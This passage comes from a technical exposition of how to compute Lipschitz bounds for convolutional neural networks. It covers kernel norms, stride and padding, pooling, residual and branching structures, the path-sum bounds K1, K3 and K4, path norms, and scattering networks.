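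‖y‖ₚ ≤ (Σₘ ‖Aₘ‖ₚ) · ‖x‖ₚ,

where ‖Aₘ‖ₚ is the operator norm of Aₘ. The three matrices in the example are [[1, 0], [1, 0]], [[1, 1], [0, 2]] and [[−1, 0], [−1, 0]].

| Method | p = ∞ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 4 | 5 | 3.66 |
| Norm matrix | 4 | 5 | 4.13 |
| Schur test | – | – | 4.47 |
| Sum over positions | 4 | 7 | 5.12 |

For p = 1 and p = ∞ the norm-matrix bound is exact, so the sum over positions can't be smaller. For p = 2 either bound can be the smaller one. In a 1×1 convolution, which many networks use to mix channels, each kernel has a single weight. There is then only one matrix A, and the sum over positions is its spectral norm, which is exact. For A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] this is √2, while the norm matrix replaces −1 with 1 and gives 2. With 64 channels and a similar pattern of signs, the sum over positions gives 8 and the norm matrix gives 64.

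The norm matrix gives a tighter bound than the sum over positions when different channels use different kernel positions. For example, a layer with nine channels and 3×3 kernels can shift each channel by a different offset without mixing them. Its norm matrix is the identity, which gives an exact bound of 1. The sum over positions has nine terms of 1 each and gives 9.

The bound can't be much looser than it is in these two examples. If a kernel has n positions, the sum over positions is at most n times the layer's exact spectral norm. When the input is zero except at one pixel with arbitrary channel values v, the output contains Aₘv at position m, so each of the n norms in the sum is at most the norm of the layer.

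The bound from the norm matrix is at most √(nc) times the layer's exact spectral norm, where c is the number of input or output channels, whichever is smaller. An input that is zero except for a single 1 in one channel shows that the squares of all the weights leaving that channel add up to at most the squared spectral norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared entries in that channel's column of the norm matrix then add up to at most n times that squared norm. Summing over the input channels gives the result for input channels, and the same argument applied to the transposed layer gives it for output channels. For 3×3 kernels with 64 channels on each side, the norm-matrix bound is at most 24 times the exact norm, and the sum over positions is at most 9 times. Both bounds take little compute, so for p = 2 it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

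### Stride and zero padding

The formulas so far assume that the kernel visits every position. Many layers have a stride s greater than 1, so they compute only every s-th output along each axis. Most also pad the image with zeros so that the kernel can extend over the edge. Liang and Huang's Theorem 1 gives the exact L1 and L-infinity norms of such layers.

The layer computes Mx + b, where x lists the input values without the padding. Each row of M contains the weights used to compute one output value, and each column contains the weights that multiply one input value.

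When the kernel lies completely inside the image, the corresponding row of M contains all the weights that lead to that output channel. When the kernel extends over the edge, the weights that multiply padding drop out of the row, so its absolute sum can't increase. A stride removes whole rows without changing the others. The L-infinity norm of M is therefore still the largest row sum of the norm matrix, provided that the kernel fits inside the image at one of the positions it visits.

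Liang and Huang state this condition for a kernel of width k, stride s and padding of a pixels. Let c be the smallest positive integer for which cs is at least a. After c steps from the corner of the padded image, the kernel starts cs − a pixels inside the image. It must also end inside the image, so k + cs − a must not exceed the image's width. The same must hold for the height.

The paper illustrates the columns with a 5×5 kernel, a stride of 2, one pixel of padding and a 7×7 image. Along one axis, the pixels are numbered from 1 to 7, and the kernel can start at position 0 (in the padding), 2 or 4. Pixel 4 is multiplied by the fifth, third and first weights at these positions, while pixel 3 is multiplied by only the fourth and second. Because the kernel moves two pixels at a time, each pixel is multiplied by only odd-numbered or only even-numbered weights. In two dimensions, this divides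 the 25 weights into four groups of 9, 6, 6 and 4.

In general, two weights can meet the same pixel only if their distance along each axis is a multiple of the stride. They must also be no farther apart than the kernel can travel across the padded image. Let A stand for a largest possible group of such weights. The theorem then gives

L1 operator norm = maxⱼ max_A Σᵢ Σ_{m in A} |kᵢⱼ(m)|.

For each input channel and each group, we add the absolute values of the weights over all output channels, then take the largest of these totals. If the layer has one channel and all 25 weights are 1, its L-infinity norm is 25 and its L1 norm is 9.

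The kernel's limited range of movement can matter even with a stride of 1. A 5×5 kernel on a 7×7 image without padding can move by only two pixels along each axis. Each pixel is therefore multiplied by at most three weights per axis, or nine in total, so the layer's L1 norm with all weights equal to 1 is again 9.

Stride and zero padding only delete entries from the matrix, so a formula that ignores them still gives an upper bound. Liang and Huang criticise Gouk and colleagues for neglecting both, which they say may lead to incorrect results. The column-sum formula is inexact, giving 25 instead of 9 for the 5×5 example, but it is still a valid Lipschitz bound. The L-infinity formula is the same in both papers, and it can also overestimate the norm when the kernel is larger than the image. After four halvings, a 32×32 image has become a 2×2 grid, where a 3×3 kernel with padding never covers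 more than four pixels. With all weights equal to 1, the exact L-infinity norm is 4 and the formula gives 9.

For p = 2, Liang and Huang give only an upper bound, the square root of the product of the number of output positions and the sum of the squared weights. This bound grows with the size of the image, so it can be very loose. For a kernel that just copies a 32×32 image, it is 32, but the true norm is 1. Applying the Schur test to their exact L1 and L-infinity norms gives a bound of 1.

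Schoonhoven and colleagues handle strides in another way, which also makes the L1 result easier to understand. For a stride of 2, they split the image into four smaller images by whether the row and column numbers are odd or even, and split the kernel in the same way. The strided convolution is then the sum of four ordinary convolutions, like a layer with four input channels and one output channel. When all 25 weights are 1, the norm matrix of this layer is the single row (9, 6, 6, 4). Its row sum is 25 and its largest column sum is 9, as in the theorem. Its spectral norm is √(81 + 36 + 36 + 16) = 13, which is also the exact L2 norm on an unbounded grid because the weights are all positive. The Schur test gives a bound of √(25 · 9) = 15.

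### Other padding, dilation and transposed convolutions

Liang and Huang's theorem covers only zero padding. Some networks fill the border with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. The L-infinity bound still holds, because each output is still a weighted sum of image values with the same weights. But a pixel near the edge can enter the same output twice, once directly and once through its reflection, so the L1 operator norm can rise. For example, take the blur (¼, ½, ¼) and reflect the image about its first pixel. The second pixel then contributes ½ to the first output, ½ to the second and ¼ to the third. These contributions give an L1 operator norm of 1.25, although the filter's weights add up to 1.

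If each pixel appears at most r times in the padded image, padding increases the Lp norm by a factor of at most r^(1/p). In two dimensions, a pixel near a corner can appear four times, so this factor is at most 2 for p = 2 and 4 for p = 1.

A dilated convolution inserts gaps between the weights so that a small kernel covers a larger area. The gaps do not change the L1 norm of the kernel, but they make it harder to meet the condition that the kernel fits inside the image. Some of the networks in *LEAN* have 3×3 kernels with a dilation of 10, which span 21 pixels. Dilation can also cancel the effect of a stride on the L1 norm. If both are 2, all the weights lie an even number of pixels apart, so a single input pixel can be multiplied by every weight.

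A transposed convolution enlarges an image by inserting zeros between its pixels before convolving. As Schoonhoven and colleagues note, its matrix is the transpose of the matrix of a strided convolution. Transposing a matrix keeps its L2 norm and swaps its L1 and L-infinity norms. With a stride of 2 and the 5×5 kernel of ones, a transposed convolution has an L-infinity norm of 9 and an L1 norm of 25.

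### Activations and batch normalisation

ReLU and tanh have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every Lp norm, so they leave the bound unchanged.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel to keep its values in a convenient range. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, so the layer multiplies channel i by a constant gᵢ and adds another constant. Here gᵢ = γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε), where γᵢ is a learned parameter, σᵢ² is the stored variance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. As Gouk and colleagues explain, the Lipschitz constant of this step is the largest |gᵢ|.

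Multiplying the convolution's bound by this constant is valid but can give a looser bound than necessary, since the channel with the largest multiplier may not have the largest weights. If the normalisation directly follows the convolution, we can instead multiply row i of the norm matrix by |gᵢ|. With multipliers of 2 and ½, the example matrix becomes [[6, 2], [1, 1]]. The L1 bound is then 7 instead of 2 · 5 = 10, and the L2 bound is 6.45 instead of 8.26. The L-infinity bound is 8 either way because the two rows of the original matrix have the same sum. If the normalisation comes directly before a convolution, we multiply the columns of that convolution's norm matrix instead.

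### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small window of pixels with one number. Average pooling takes the mean, so it is a strided convolution with equal positive weights that add up to 1. It acts on each channel separately, and its norm matrix is the identity. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1 for p = ∞ and at most 1 for every other p.

For p = 2, the factor of 1 is often larger than necessary. With w×w windows that do not overlap, the constant is 1/w, so each 2×2 average-pooling layer halves the L2 bound. For overlapping windows, Serrurier and colleagues give the bound ⌈w/s⌉/w, where s is the stride and ⌈w/s⌉ is w/s rounded up. For 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, this is ⅔. Splitting the kernel by odd and even positions gives groups of 4, 2, 2 and 1 weights, each equal to 1/9, so the exact value on an unbounded grid is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1)/9 = 5/9.

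Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. It isn't linear, so it has no matrix, and Schoonhoven and colleagues replaced it with average pooling in their networks to compute operator norms. But we can still bound the Lipschitz constant of max pooling. If no value in a window changes by more than δ, the largest value can't change by more than δ either. Max pooling therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 for p = ∞, for any choice of windows.

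Gouk and colleagues state that most common pooling operations are at worst 1-Lipschitz in all p-norms, and Serrurier and colleagues assign max pooling a constant of 1. For finite p, max pooling meets this bound only if its windows do not overlap. With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, some pixels lie in four windows. If one of these pixels changes from 0 to 1 in a black image, it becomes the maximum in all four windows. The input difference has norm 1 for every p, but the output difference contains four 1s, so its L2 norm is 2 and its L1 norm is 4.

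The same idea gives the general constant. The p-th power of the change in each maximum is at most the sum of the p-th powers of the changes in its window. Adding over all windows counts each pixel once for every window that contains it. If no pixel is in more than r windows, the Lipschitz constant is at most r^(1/p), and a white pixel in r windows attains it. For the usual 2×2 windows with a stride of 2, r is 1 and the statement by Gouk and colleagues holds. AlexNet, however, has three max-pooling layers with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, so r is 4 for each. A product bound for AlexNet needs an extra factor of 2³ = 8 for p = 2 and 4³ = 64 for p = 1, but none for p = ∞.

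## Depth and branches: how the factors combine

Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of successive layers gives a bound for the layers combined, as long as they all use the same Lp norm. Gouk and colleagues point out that this product need not be the smallest valid bound, even if each factor is the smallest for its own layer.

For example, applying the kernel (1, 1, −1) twice has the same effect as applying (1, 2, −1, −2, 1) once. The L1 norm of the combined kernel is 7, which is less than the product of the two separate norms, 3 · 3 = 9. For the second convolution to output 9, the first would have to output 3, 3 and −3 at positions n, n − 1 and n − 2. With input values between −1 and 1, the 3 at position n requires the input at position n − 2 to be −1, while the 3 at position n − 1 requires the same input to be 1.

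A ReLU between the two convolutions leaves the L-infinity constant at 7, because near a constant positive input all the hidden values are positive and ReLU has no effect. The factor is at most 6 where ReLU sets some of the hidden values to 0.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) gives two reasons why product bounds are loose. The signal that a layer enlarges most may not be one that the previous layer can produce, and ReLU and max pooling tend to bring signals closer together.

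The error grows with depth. Ten convolutions with (1, 1, −1), with no activations between them, equal one convolution with a 21-weight kernel whose L1 norm is 3,839. The product bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, about 15 times as large, although each factor of 3 is exact for p = ∞. For p = 2, the exact factor per layer is √5. The same wave is the worst input for all ten layers, so the exact constant is (√5)¹⁰ = 3,125. Using 3 instead of √5 overstates the constant by 34 per cent for each layer and about 19-fold for all ten.

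### Sums and parallel outputs

If a network adds the outputs of two branches with bounds L₁ and L₂, the triangle inequality gives L₁ + L₂ as a bound for the sum. Residual networks consist largely of such additions. Each residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a short chain of layers, so Gouk and colleagues bound it by 1 plus the product of the bounds in g. The bounds of successive blocks then multiply. For two blocks whose inner chains have bounds a and b,

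(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab,

with one term for each of the four routes through the blocks. Sixteen blocks with an inner bound of ½ give 1.5¹⁶, or about 657.

The rule for sums never gives a residual block x + g(x) a bound below 1. For example, if g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every difference, but the rule gives 1.5. If g is a single convolution with no activation, we can avoid this overestimate by adding its kernel to the identity kernel before taking the L1 norm. Adding (¼, −½, ¼) to the identity kernel (0, 1, 0) gives the blur (¼, ½, ¼), which has an L1 norm of 1, while the rule gives 2.

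Other networks concatenate their branches, which means that they keep the outputs side by side as separate channels. The p-th power of the Lp norm is then the sum over the branches, so the bound is

(L₁ᵖ + L₂ᵖ)^(1/p),

or the larger of L₁ and L₂ for p = ∞. Four branches that each copy the input have a combined constant of 4 for p = 1, 2 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. If each branch instead receives its own share of the input channels, as in a grouped convolution, the largest branch bound is enough for every p.

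Some networks also output features from every layer, and concatenation can then count the same part of a difference several times. Zou and colleagues avoid this for p = 2 by keeping track of energy, the squared L2 norm. Let yₘ be the energy of the difference that layer m passes on, and zₘ the energy that it sends to its output. The calculation starts with y₀ = 1 and uses three limits:

- yₘ + zₘ ≤ Bₘ⁽¹⁾ · yₘ₋₁
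- yₘ ≤ Bₘ⁽²⁾ · yₘ₋₁
- zₘ ≤ Bₘ⁽³⁾ · yₘ₋₁

Each B is a Bessel bound, the largest factor by which a group of filters can together multiply a signal's energy. The three groups are all the filters in the layer, those leading to the next layer, and those leading to the output. The final layer has only the third limit. A linear program finds the largest possible total of the zₘ, and the square root of that total is a Lipschitz bound for the network. If every Bessel bound is 1, the Lipschitz bound is 1 for any number of layers, because energy that leaves through an output can't continue to the next layer. By comparison, concatenating M outputs that each have a Lipschitz bound of 1 gives a bound of √M. L1 norms can't provide this improvement because they measure each filter separately.

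### Merging branches with a pointwise norm

Balan and colleagues also consider networks that merge branches y₁, …, y_K into one signal by taking a norm at each position:

z(n) = (|y₁(n)|ʳ + … + |y_K(n)|ʳ)^(1/r).

With r = 2 this is the root of the sum of squares, and with r = ∞ it is the largest magnitude. By the triangle inequality, the change in z at any position is at most the r-norm of the changes in the branches, which is at most the sum of their magnitudes. So if each branch is one convolution, the sum of the kernels' L1 norms is a Lipschitz bound for the merged signal, for any r and p.

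Adding the norms is often wasteful. If the branches have bounds L₁, …, L_K in the Lp norm, we can use

(L₁ˢ + … + L_Kˢ)^(1/s), where s = min(p, r).

To prove this for r ≤ p, we apply the triangle inequality to the r-th powers of the changes, measured in the norm with exponent p/r, which is at least 1 as the inequality requires. For r > p, the pointwise r-norm is at most the pointwise p-norm, and taking the Lp norm of the pointwise p-norm gives the same result as concatenation. For three branches with a bound of 2 each, plain addition gives a combined bound of 6. The sharper rule gives 2√3, or about 3.46, for p = r = 2, and 2 for p = r = ∞.

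Max pooling is a merge of this kind if the values are non-negative, as they are after ReLU. Zou and colleagues illustrate it with the signal (1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7) and windows of two values. Splitting the signal into (1, 4, 1, 6) and (3, 2, 5, 7) and taking the larger value at each position gives the pooled signal (3, 4, 5, 7). For p = ∞, the merge rule gives the exact constant of 1. For p = 2, it gives √2, which is too large because the two halves contain different pixels, so the energy of the difference between two input signals is split between the halves.

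### Products and squares

Some networks multiply two branches point by point. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes sequences, one branch carries information and another, the gate, lets it through or blocks it. Multiplication has no finite global Lipschitz constant. For example, if both factors rise from 1,000 to 1,001, the product rises by 2,001.

A finite bound therefore requires a limit on the size of the signals themselves. Write u and v for the branches at one input, and ũ and ṽ for the branches at another. Adding and subtracting uṽ gives

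uv − ũṽ = u(v − ṽ) + (u − ũ)ṽ.

If no value in the first branch exceeds A₁ in magnitude and none in the second exceeds A₂, the product has the Lipschitz bound A₁L₂ + A₂L₁.

L1 norms can supply these limits too, because the peak gain of a convolution is the L1 norm of its kernel. Balan and colleagues require the input values and the L1 norms of all filters to be at most 1. Every convolution and product then stays between −1 and 1, so multiplying two branches adds their bounds. They say their three-layer example meets these conditions, but its filters have L1 norms of about 2.

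Biases cancel when we subtract two outputs, but they affect amplitude. A convolution with bias b can produce values up to ‖k‖₁ · A + |b| from an input with peak A. Zou and colleagues instead require the activation before the multiplication to stay between −1 and 1, as tanh and the sigmoid do, so they need no condition on the filters or biases.

Squaring is similar. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), squaring enlarges a difference by at most twice the amplitude. Balan and colleagues study networks that square the magnitude of every convolution's output, for inputs with values of at most R, and require

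‖k‖₁ ≤ min(1/√R, 1/(2R)).

The limit 1/√R keeps the amplitude from growing, because a convolution output of at most √R has a square of at most R. The limit 1/(2R) keeps convolution outputs to at most ½, so that squaring them doesn't enlarge any difference. The L1 norms must be at most ½ for inputs up to 1, and at most 1/510 for raw pixel values up to 255. If the inputs have no natural limit, the paper suggests putting a scaled tanh in front of the network.

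### A procedure for any feed-forward network

These rules give a bound for any network without loops. Each node gets a Lipschitz bound L and, if the network contains products or squares, an amplitude bound A.

1. Choose p. Set L = 1 at the input, and set A to the largest magnitude that an input value can have.
2. Go through the nodes in an order that puts each node after all the nodes that feed into it.
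3. Calculate L and A for each node from the table below.
4. Combine the values of L at the outputs with the concatenation rule.

| Operation | Lipschitz bound | Amplitude bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with kernel k and bias b | ‖k‖₁ · L | ‖k‖₁ · A + \|b\| |
| ReLU or tanh | L | A |
| Sum | L₁ + L₂ | A₁ + A₂ |
| Pointwise r-norm, with s = min(p, r) | (L₁ˢ + L₂ˢ)^(1/s) | (A₁ʳ + A₂ʳ)^(1/r) |
| Product | A₁L₂ + A₂L₁ | A₁A₂ |
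| Square | 2AL | A² |

We can treat a layer with several channels as one convolution per kernel, followed by sums, or as a single node, in which case we multiply L by the layer's operator norm or any upper bound on it. The procedure visits each connection once. It is correct by induction, since each rule gives a valid bound whenever the bounds for the earlier nodes are valid.

Suppose a network convolves its input with (1, 1, −1), applies ReLU, and sends the result to two branches. One branch convolves it with the blur (¼, ½, ¼) and the other with the edge detector (1, 0, −1). Each branch applies ReLU again, and the network adds their outputs. The network has no biases, and its input values lie between −1 and 1.

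| Node | L | A |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| After (1, 1, −1) and ReLU | 3 | 3 |
| Blur branch | 3 | 3 |
| Edge branch | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 |

The bound is 9 for every p. For p = ∞, the exact constant is 6.5, which the network attains when all its neurons are active. The two branches then act like a single kernel, (1¼, ½, −¾), in which the last weights partly cancel.

Other ways of merging the branches change only the last step. Taking the larger of the two branches gives a bound of 6 for p = ∞, and the root of the sum of squares gives √(9 + 36), or about 6.7, for p = 2. Multiplying the branches gives a bound of 3 · 6 + 6 · 3 = 36.

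### The path-sum bound

For p = ∞, we get the product bound if each node is a whole layer. The bound is often smaller if each node is a single channel, because the largest factor in one layer may belong to a channel that the next layer has only small weights on.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define this second bound for general weight matrices. Let W₀, …, W_ℓ be the matrices of the layers, and write |W| for W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The path-sum bound, which they call K3, is

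K3 = ‖ |W_ℓ| · … · |W₁| · |W₀| ‖.

Each entry of this matrix product corresponds to one input value and one output value. To calculate it, we multiply the absolute weights along each route between the two values, then add up these products.

The proof that K3 is a Lipschitz bound for p = 1 and p = ∞ starts from the slope of the network. Almost everywhere, the matrix of its derivatives is

W_ℓ D_ℓ · … · W₁ D₁ W₀.

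Here each D is a diagonal matrix of activation function slopes. For ReLU these slopes are 0 or 1, and the argument holds for any slopes from 0 to 1. Multiplying out the matrices gives one term per route, and each term's magnitude is at most the product of the absolute weights along its route. The magnitude of each derivative is therefore at most the corresponding entry of |W_ℓ| · … · |W₀|. For p = 1 and p = ∞ the operator norm is a sum of such magnitudes, so K3 is at least the Lipschitz constant.

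K3 is also at most the product bound. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and for p = 1 and p = ∞, taking the absolute values of a matrix's entries does not change its norm.

For p = 2, the path-sum bound K3 is still a Lipschitz bound, but it can exceed the product bound. For example, suppose two layers both have the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Its spectral norm is √2, so the product bound is 2. Replacing the entries with their absolute values raises the norm to 2, so the path-sum bound is 4.

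In a convolutional network we can calculate K3 from the norm matrices. Kernels of absolute values have no negative weights, so nothing cancels when we convolve them, and their L1 norms multiply exactly. On an unbounded grid with stride 1, K3 is therefore the norm of N_ℓ · … · N₀, where N_i is the norm matrix of layer i. Edges and strides can lower K3 but never raise it. If we apply the example layer with norm matrix [[3, 1], [2, 2]] twice, the product of the norm matrices is [[11, 5], [10, 6]]. For p = 1 its norm is 21, while the product bound is 5² = 25. For p = ∞ both bounds are 16. A residual block contributes the identity matrix plus the product of the norm matrices in its inner chain.

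With one channel per layer, K3 equals the product bound, which is 59,049 for the ten convolutions above. K3 can account for how channels are connected but not for the signs of the weights.

If no weight is negative, signs don't matter and K3 equals the norm of the linear network left after removing the activations. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) proves that this norm is then a Lipschitz bound for the original network. With ReLU it is the exact constant, because a large enough positive input activates every neuron that depends on the input.

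### Allowing for cancellation: K1 and K4

With negative weights, the norm of the linear network is not a valid bound. For example, removing the ReLUs from ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) leaves a linear part of 0, although the function's constant is 1 for any non-zero b. Combettes and Pesquet found a way to use part of the cancellation. They write ReLU as half the identity plus half the absolute value:

ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|.

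The slope of ReLU is therefore ½ + ½z, where z is 1 or −1. For two layers this splits the matrix of derivatives into ½W₁W₀ and ½W₁ZW₀, where Z is a diagonal matrix of signs. The first part is half the linear network, with all its cancellation. In the second part, Z can change signs but not enlarge any vector, so its norm is at most ½‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖. The bound, which Pintore and Després call K1, is

K1 = ½(‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖).

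For three layers it is

K1 = ¼(‖W₂W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖).

In general, K1 is an average over all the ways to cut the network into blocks at its activation steps. For each way, we multiply the matrices within each block, take the norm of each result, and multiply these norms together. Combettes and Pesquet proved the formula for p = 2, and Pintore and Després extended it to every p. K1 lies between the norm of the linear network and the product bound.

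Pintore and Després then combined the two ideas for p = 1 and p = ∞. Their bound K4 uses the same cuts as K1, but it replaces the entries of each block by their absolute values and multiplies the blocks before taking the norm. For two layers this gives

K4 = ½(‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖ |W₁| · |W₀| ‖).

K4 is never larger than K1 or K3, and neither of these is larger than the product bound.

The table compares the bounds for p = ∞ on three two-layer networks. The first computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) with weights of 1 and −1. The second computes the same function in the form 0.1 · ReLU(10x) − 10 · ReLU(0.1x − 0.1b). The third applies the filter (1, 1, −1) twice with a ReLU in between.

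| | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) | Same function, rescaled | (1, 1, −1) twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| K4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| K1 | 1 | 50.5 | 8 |
| K3 (path sum) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Product bound | 2 | 101 | 9 |

Rescaling does not affect K3 or K4, since along each route the factor of 10 in one layer cancels the factor of 0.1 in the other. K1 and the product bound multiply norms from separate blocks, so rescaling can make them arbitrarily large without changing the function.

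In deep networks, K1 and K4 remove only part of the error. If we put ReLUs between the ten convolutions with (1, 1, −1), both bounds are about 17,438 for p = ∞. The exact constant is at least 3,839, because ReLU has no effect near a constant positive input. The average for K1 includes the product bound, so K1 can't be smaller than the product bound divided by 2 once for each activation step.

In a network with 50 weight layers, a recursion can compute the average for K1 without listing its 2⁴⁹ terms. It uses only the norm of each block of consecutive layers, and there are 1,275 of these. The same method works for K4 if we add up the matrices before taking the norm, which gives a valid bound no larger than K4. The blocks can be large, however, since ten 3×3 kernels in a row combine into one 21×21 kernel.

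To include max pooling, Pintore and Després use the formula max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|, which has the same form as the one for ReLU. Bounding the two halves separately does not loosen the bound for p = 1. For p = ∞, it gives a bound of 2 for each pairwise comparison, although the true Lipschitz constant of the maximum is 1.

### Path norms in learning theory

Learning theorists also use this sum over routes. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) wanted to bound how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data, without relying on the number of weights. They proposed penalising the L1 path norm, which is the sum, over all routes from the inputs to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each route. For a network with a single output and no biases, this norm equals K3 for p = ∞. They explain that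 large weights leading into a neuron matter little if the weights leading out of it are small.

They also proved that, among all weights that make a layered ReLU network compute a given function, the smallest path norm equals the smallest product of the layers' L-infinity norms. The first network in the table above attains both minima. The rescaled one has the same path norm but a much larger product.

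The guarantee that Neyshabur and colleagues derived for new data contains a factor that doubles with every layer. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the depth, and extends the theory to networks with biases, skip connections and pooling. The paper cites experiments in which the path norm rose as the gap between training and test error grew, while products of operator norms fell. The guarantee is still far from useful for real networks. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, the path norm is 1.3 × 10³⁰ and would have to be about 10 or less for the guarantee to be useful.

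Such a network has too many routes to list. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) estimate in *Path-conditioned training* that ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³. But we can add them up in a single pass through the network if we replace the weights by their absolute values and feed in an image of ones. If we also set the biases to 0, the largest output is K3 for p = ∞.

Gonon and colleagues replace max pooling with a sum in this calculation, because the path norm includes every path. For a Lipschitz bound in the L-infinity norm, we can leave max pooling in place, since the largest value in a window can't change by more than the value that changes most. AlexNet has three max-pooling layers with 3×3 windows, so this can reduce the bound by a factor of up to 9³ = 729.

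In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) use the products along the routes to bound how much a network's output changes when its weights change and the input x stays the same. If no weight changes sign, the L1 norm of the output change is at most max(‖x‖_∞, 1) times the sum of the absolute changes in the products along all routes. When a network is pruned by setting weights to 0, this sum equals the difference between the path norms before and after. Each norm took about 15 milliseconds to compute for ResNet-18.

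Lebeurrier and colleagues rescale the weights of a ReLU network before training. This affects how the network learns but doesn't change its function or the product of the weights along each path through it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their method reached the same accuracy as ordinary training in two-thirds as many epochs (passes through the data).

Other researchers have studied the path norm as a measure of complexity. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) analyses deep networks trained with a path-norm penalty. Its results hold for any Lipschitz activation function, although invariance under rescaling holds only for ReLU and similar functions. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) derives error bounds for such a penalty in one-hidden-layer networks whose activation is a power of ReLU.

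*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) applies the path norm to the change in the weights since the start of training. In the paper's experiments, this norm was much smaller than the ordinary path norm. However, it cannot replace K3 as a Lipschitz bound, because it is 0 for a network at its initial weights, even though that network can still be sensitive to its input.

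## Constructed networks: the L1 bound against known constants

Balan and colleagues computed the L1 bound for two small networks whose filters they had designed rather than trained. For the first network we know the exact Lipschitz constant for p = 2, and for the second they estimated it by simulation. The bound was about six times too large for the first network and much further off for the second.

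### A scattering network

The first example is a scattering network, a kind of convolutional network that Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. Its filters are wavelets, short oscillating signals that the designer chooses in advance, so there are no weights to learn. The network is a tree. Each node convolves its signal with several wavelets of different widths, takes the absolute value of each result, and sends each one to its own node in the next layer. Each node also smooths its signal with a wide averaging filter to produce an output. A classifier can use all the outputs as features.

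According to *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski and Bölcskei, 2015), Mallat proved that the features stop depending on the position of the signal as the scale of the wavelets grows, and that small deformations of the signal change the features only slightly. The second result depends on the Lipschitz constant because a small deformation changes the signal by a limited amount, and the constant limits how much larger the resulting change in the features can be.

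Balan and colleagues use the Haar wavelet, which is 1 on the first half of an interval of length 1 and −1 on the second half. They also use two stretched copies, one with width 2 and height ½ and the other with width 4 and height ¼. The area under each wavelet's absolute value is 1, so all three have an L1 norm of 1. The averaging filter is a box of width 8 and height ⅛, so its L1 norm is also 1.

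With three wavelets at each node and three layers of wavelets, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes and therefore 40 outputs. Each output is computed using only filters with L1 norm 1 and absolute values, neither of which can enlarge the difference between two inputs, so each output has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Concatenating the 40 outputs gives a bound of √40, or about 6.3, for p = 2.

The exact constant is 1. It is at least 1 because a very broad signal passes through the averaging filter at the first node almost unchanged, and Bessel bounds, explained below, show that it is at most 1.

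Since the L1 factor along every path is exactly 1, the excess appears only when we combine the 40 outputs. The calculation allows a difference between two inputs to reach every output at full strength, which is impossible. A wavelet almost entirely removes a very broad signal, because its positive and negative halves cancel, and the averaging filter almost entirely removes a rapidly oscillating one.

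Some of this cancellation happens within single filters. The spectral norm of each Haar wavelet is only about 0.72. If we use spectral norms instead of L1 norms but still treat every path separately, the bound falls from 6.3 to 3.0. The remaining factor of 3 comes from the branching alone.

Each extra layer roughly triples the number of outputs, so the L1 bound grows by a factor of about √3 while the exact constant stays at 1. Ten layers of wavelets give 88,573 outputs and an L1 bound of about 298. Using spectral norms along each path reduces the bound to about 16.

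Any bound smaller than √40 has to use the signs of the weights, not just the L1 norms and the layout. Replacing each wavelet by its absolute value, which is a box, leaves the L1 norms and the layout the same. But a very broad positive signal then passes along every path almost unchanged, so the exact constant of the modified network is √40.

For p = ∞, the bound for concatenated outputs is the largest of the separate bounds, which is 1. A constant input attains this bound, so it cannot be improved.

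### Bessel bounds

In symbols, the Bessel bound of a group of filters with the same input is the smallest B for which every signal f satisfies

‖f * g₁‖₂² + ‖f * g₂‖₂² + … ≤ B · ‖f‖₂².

By Plancherel's identity, a filter g multiplies the energy at each frequency ω by |ĝ(ω)|². A group of filters with a shared input multiplies it by the sum of these factors. The smallest valid B is therefore the peak of the sum,

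B = max_ω ( |ĝ₁(ω)|² + |ĝ₂(ω)|² + … ),

as Balan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks with Applications to MRI Processing*, states in a lemma.

If we treat the filters separately, we add their peaks instead, which gives a larger number whenever the filters peak at different frequencies. For example, the filters (½, ½) and (½, −½) both have an L1 norm of 1. The first multiplies the energy at frequency ω by cos²(ω/2) and the second by sin²(ω/2), so their outputs together have the same energy as the input. The signal (4, 2) has energy 16 + 4 = 20. The first filter turns it into (2, 3, 1), with energy 14, and the second into (2, −1, −1), with energy 6. The L1 norms alone give a bound of 40 on the total.

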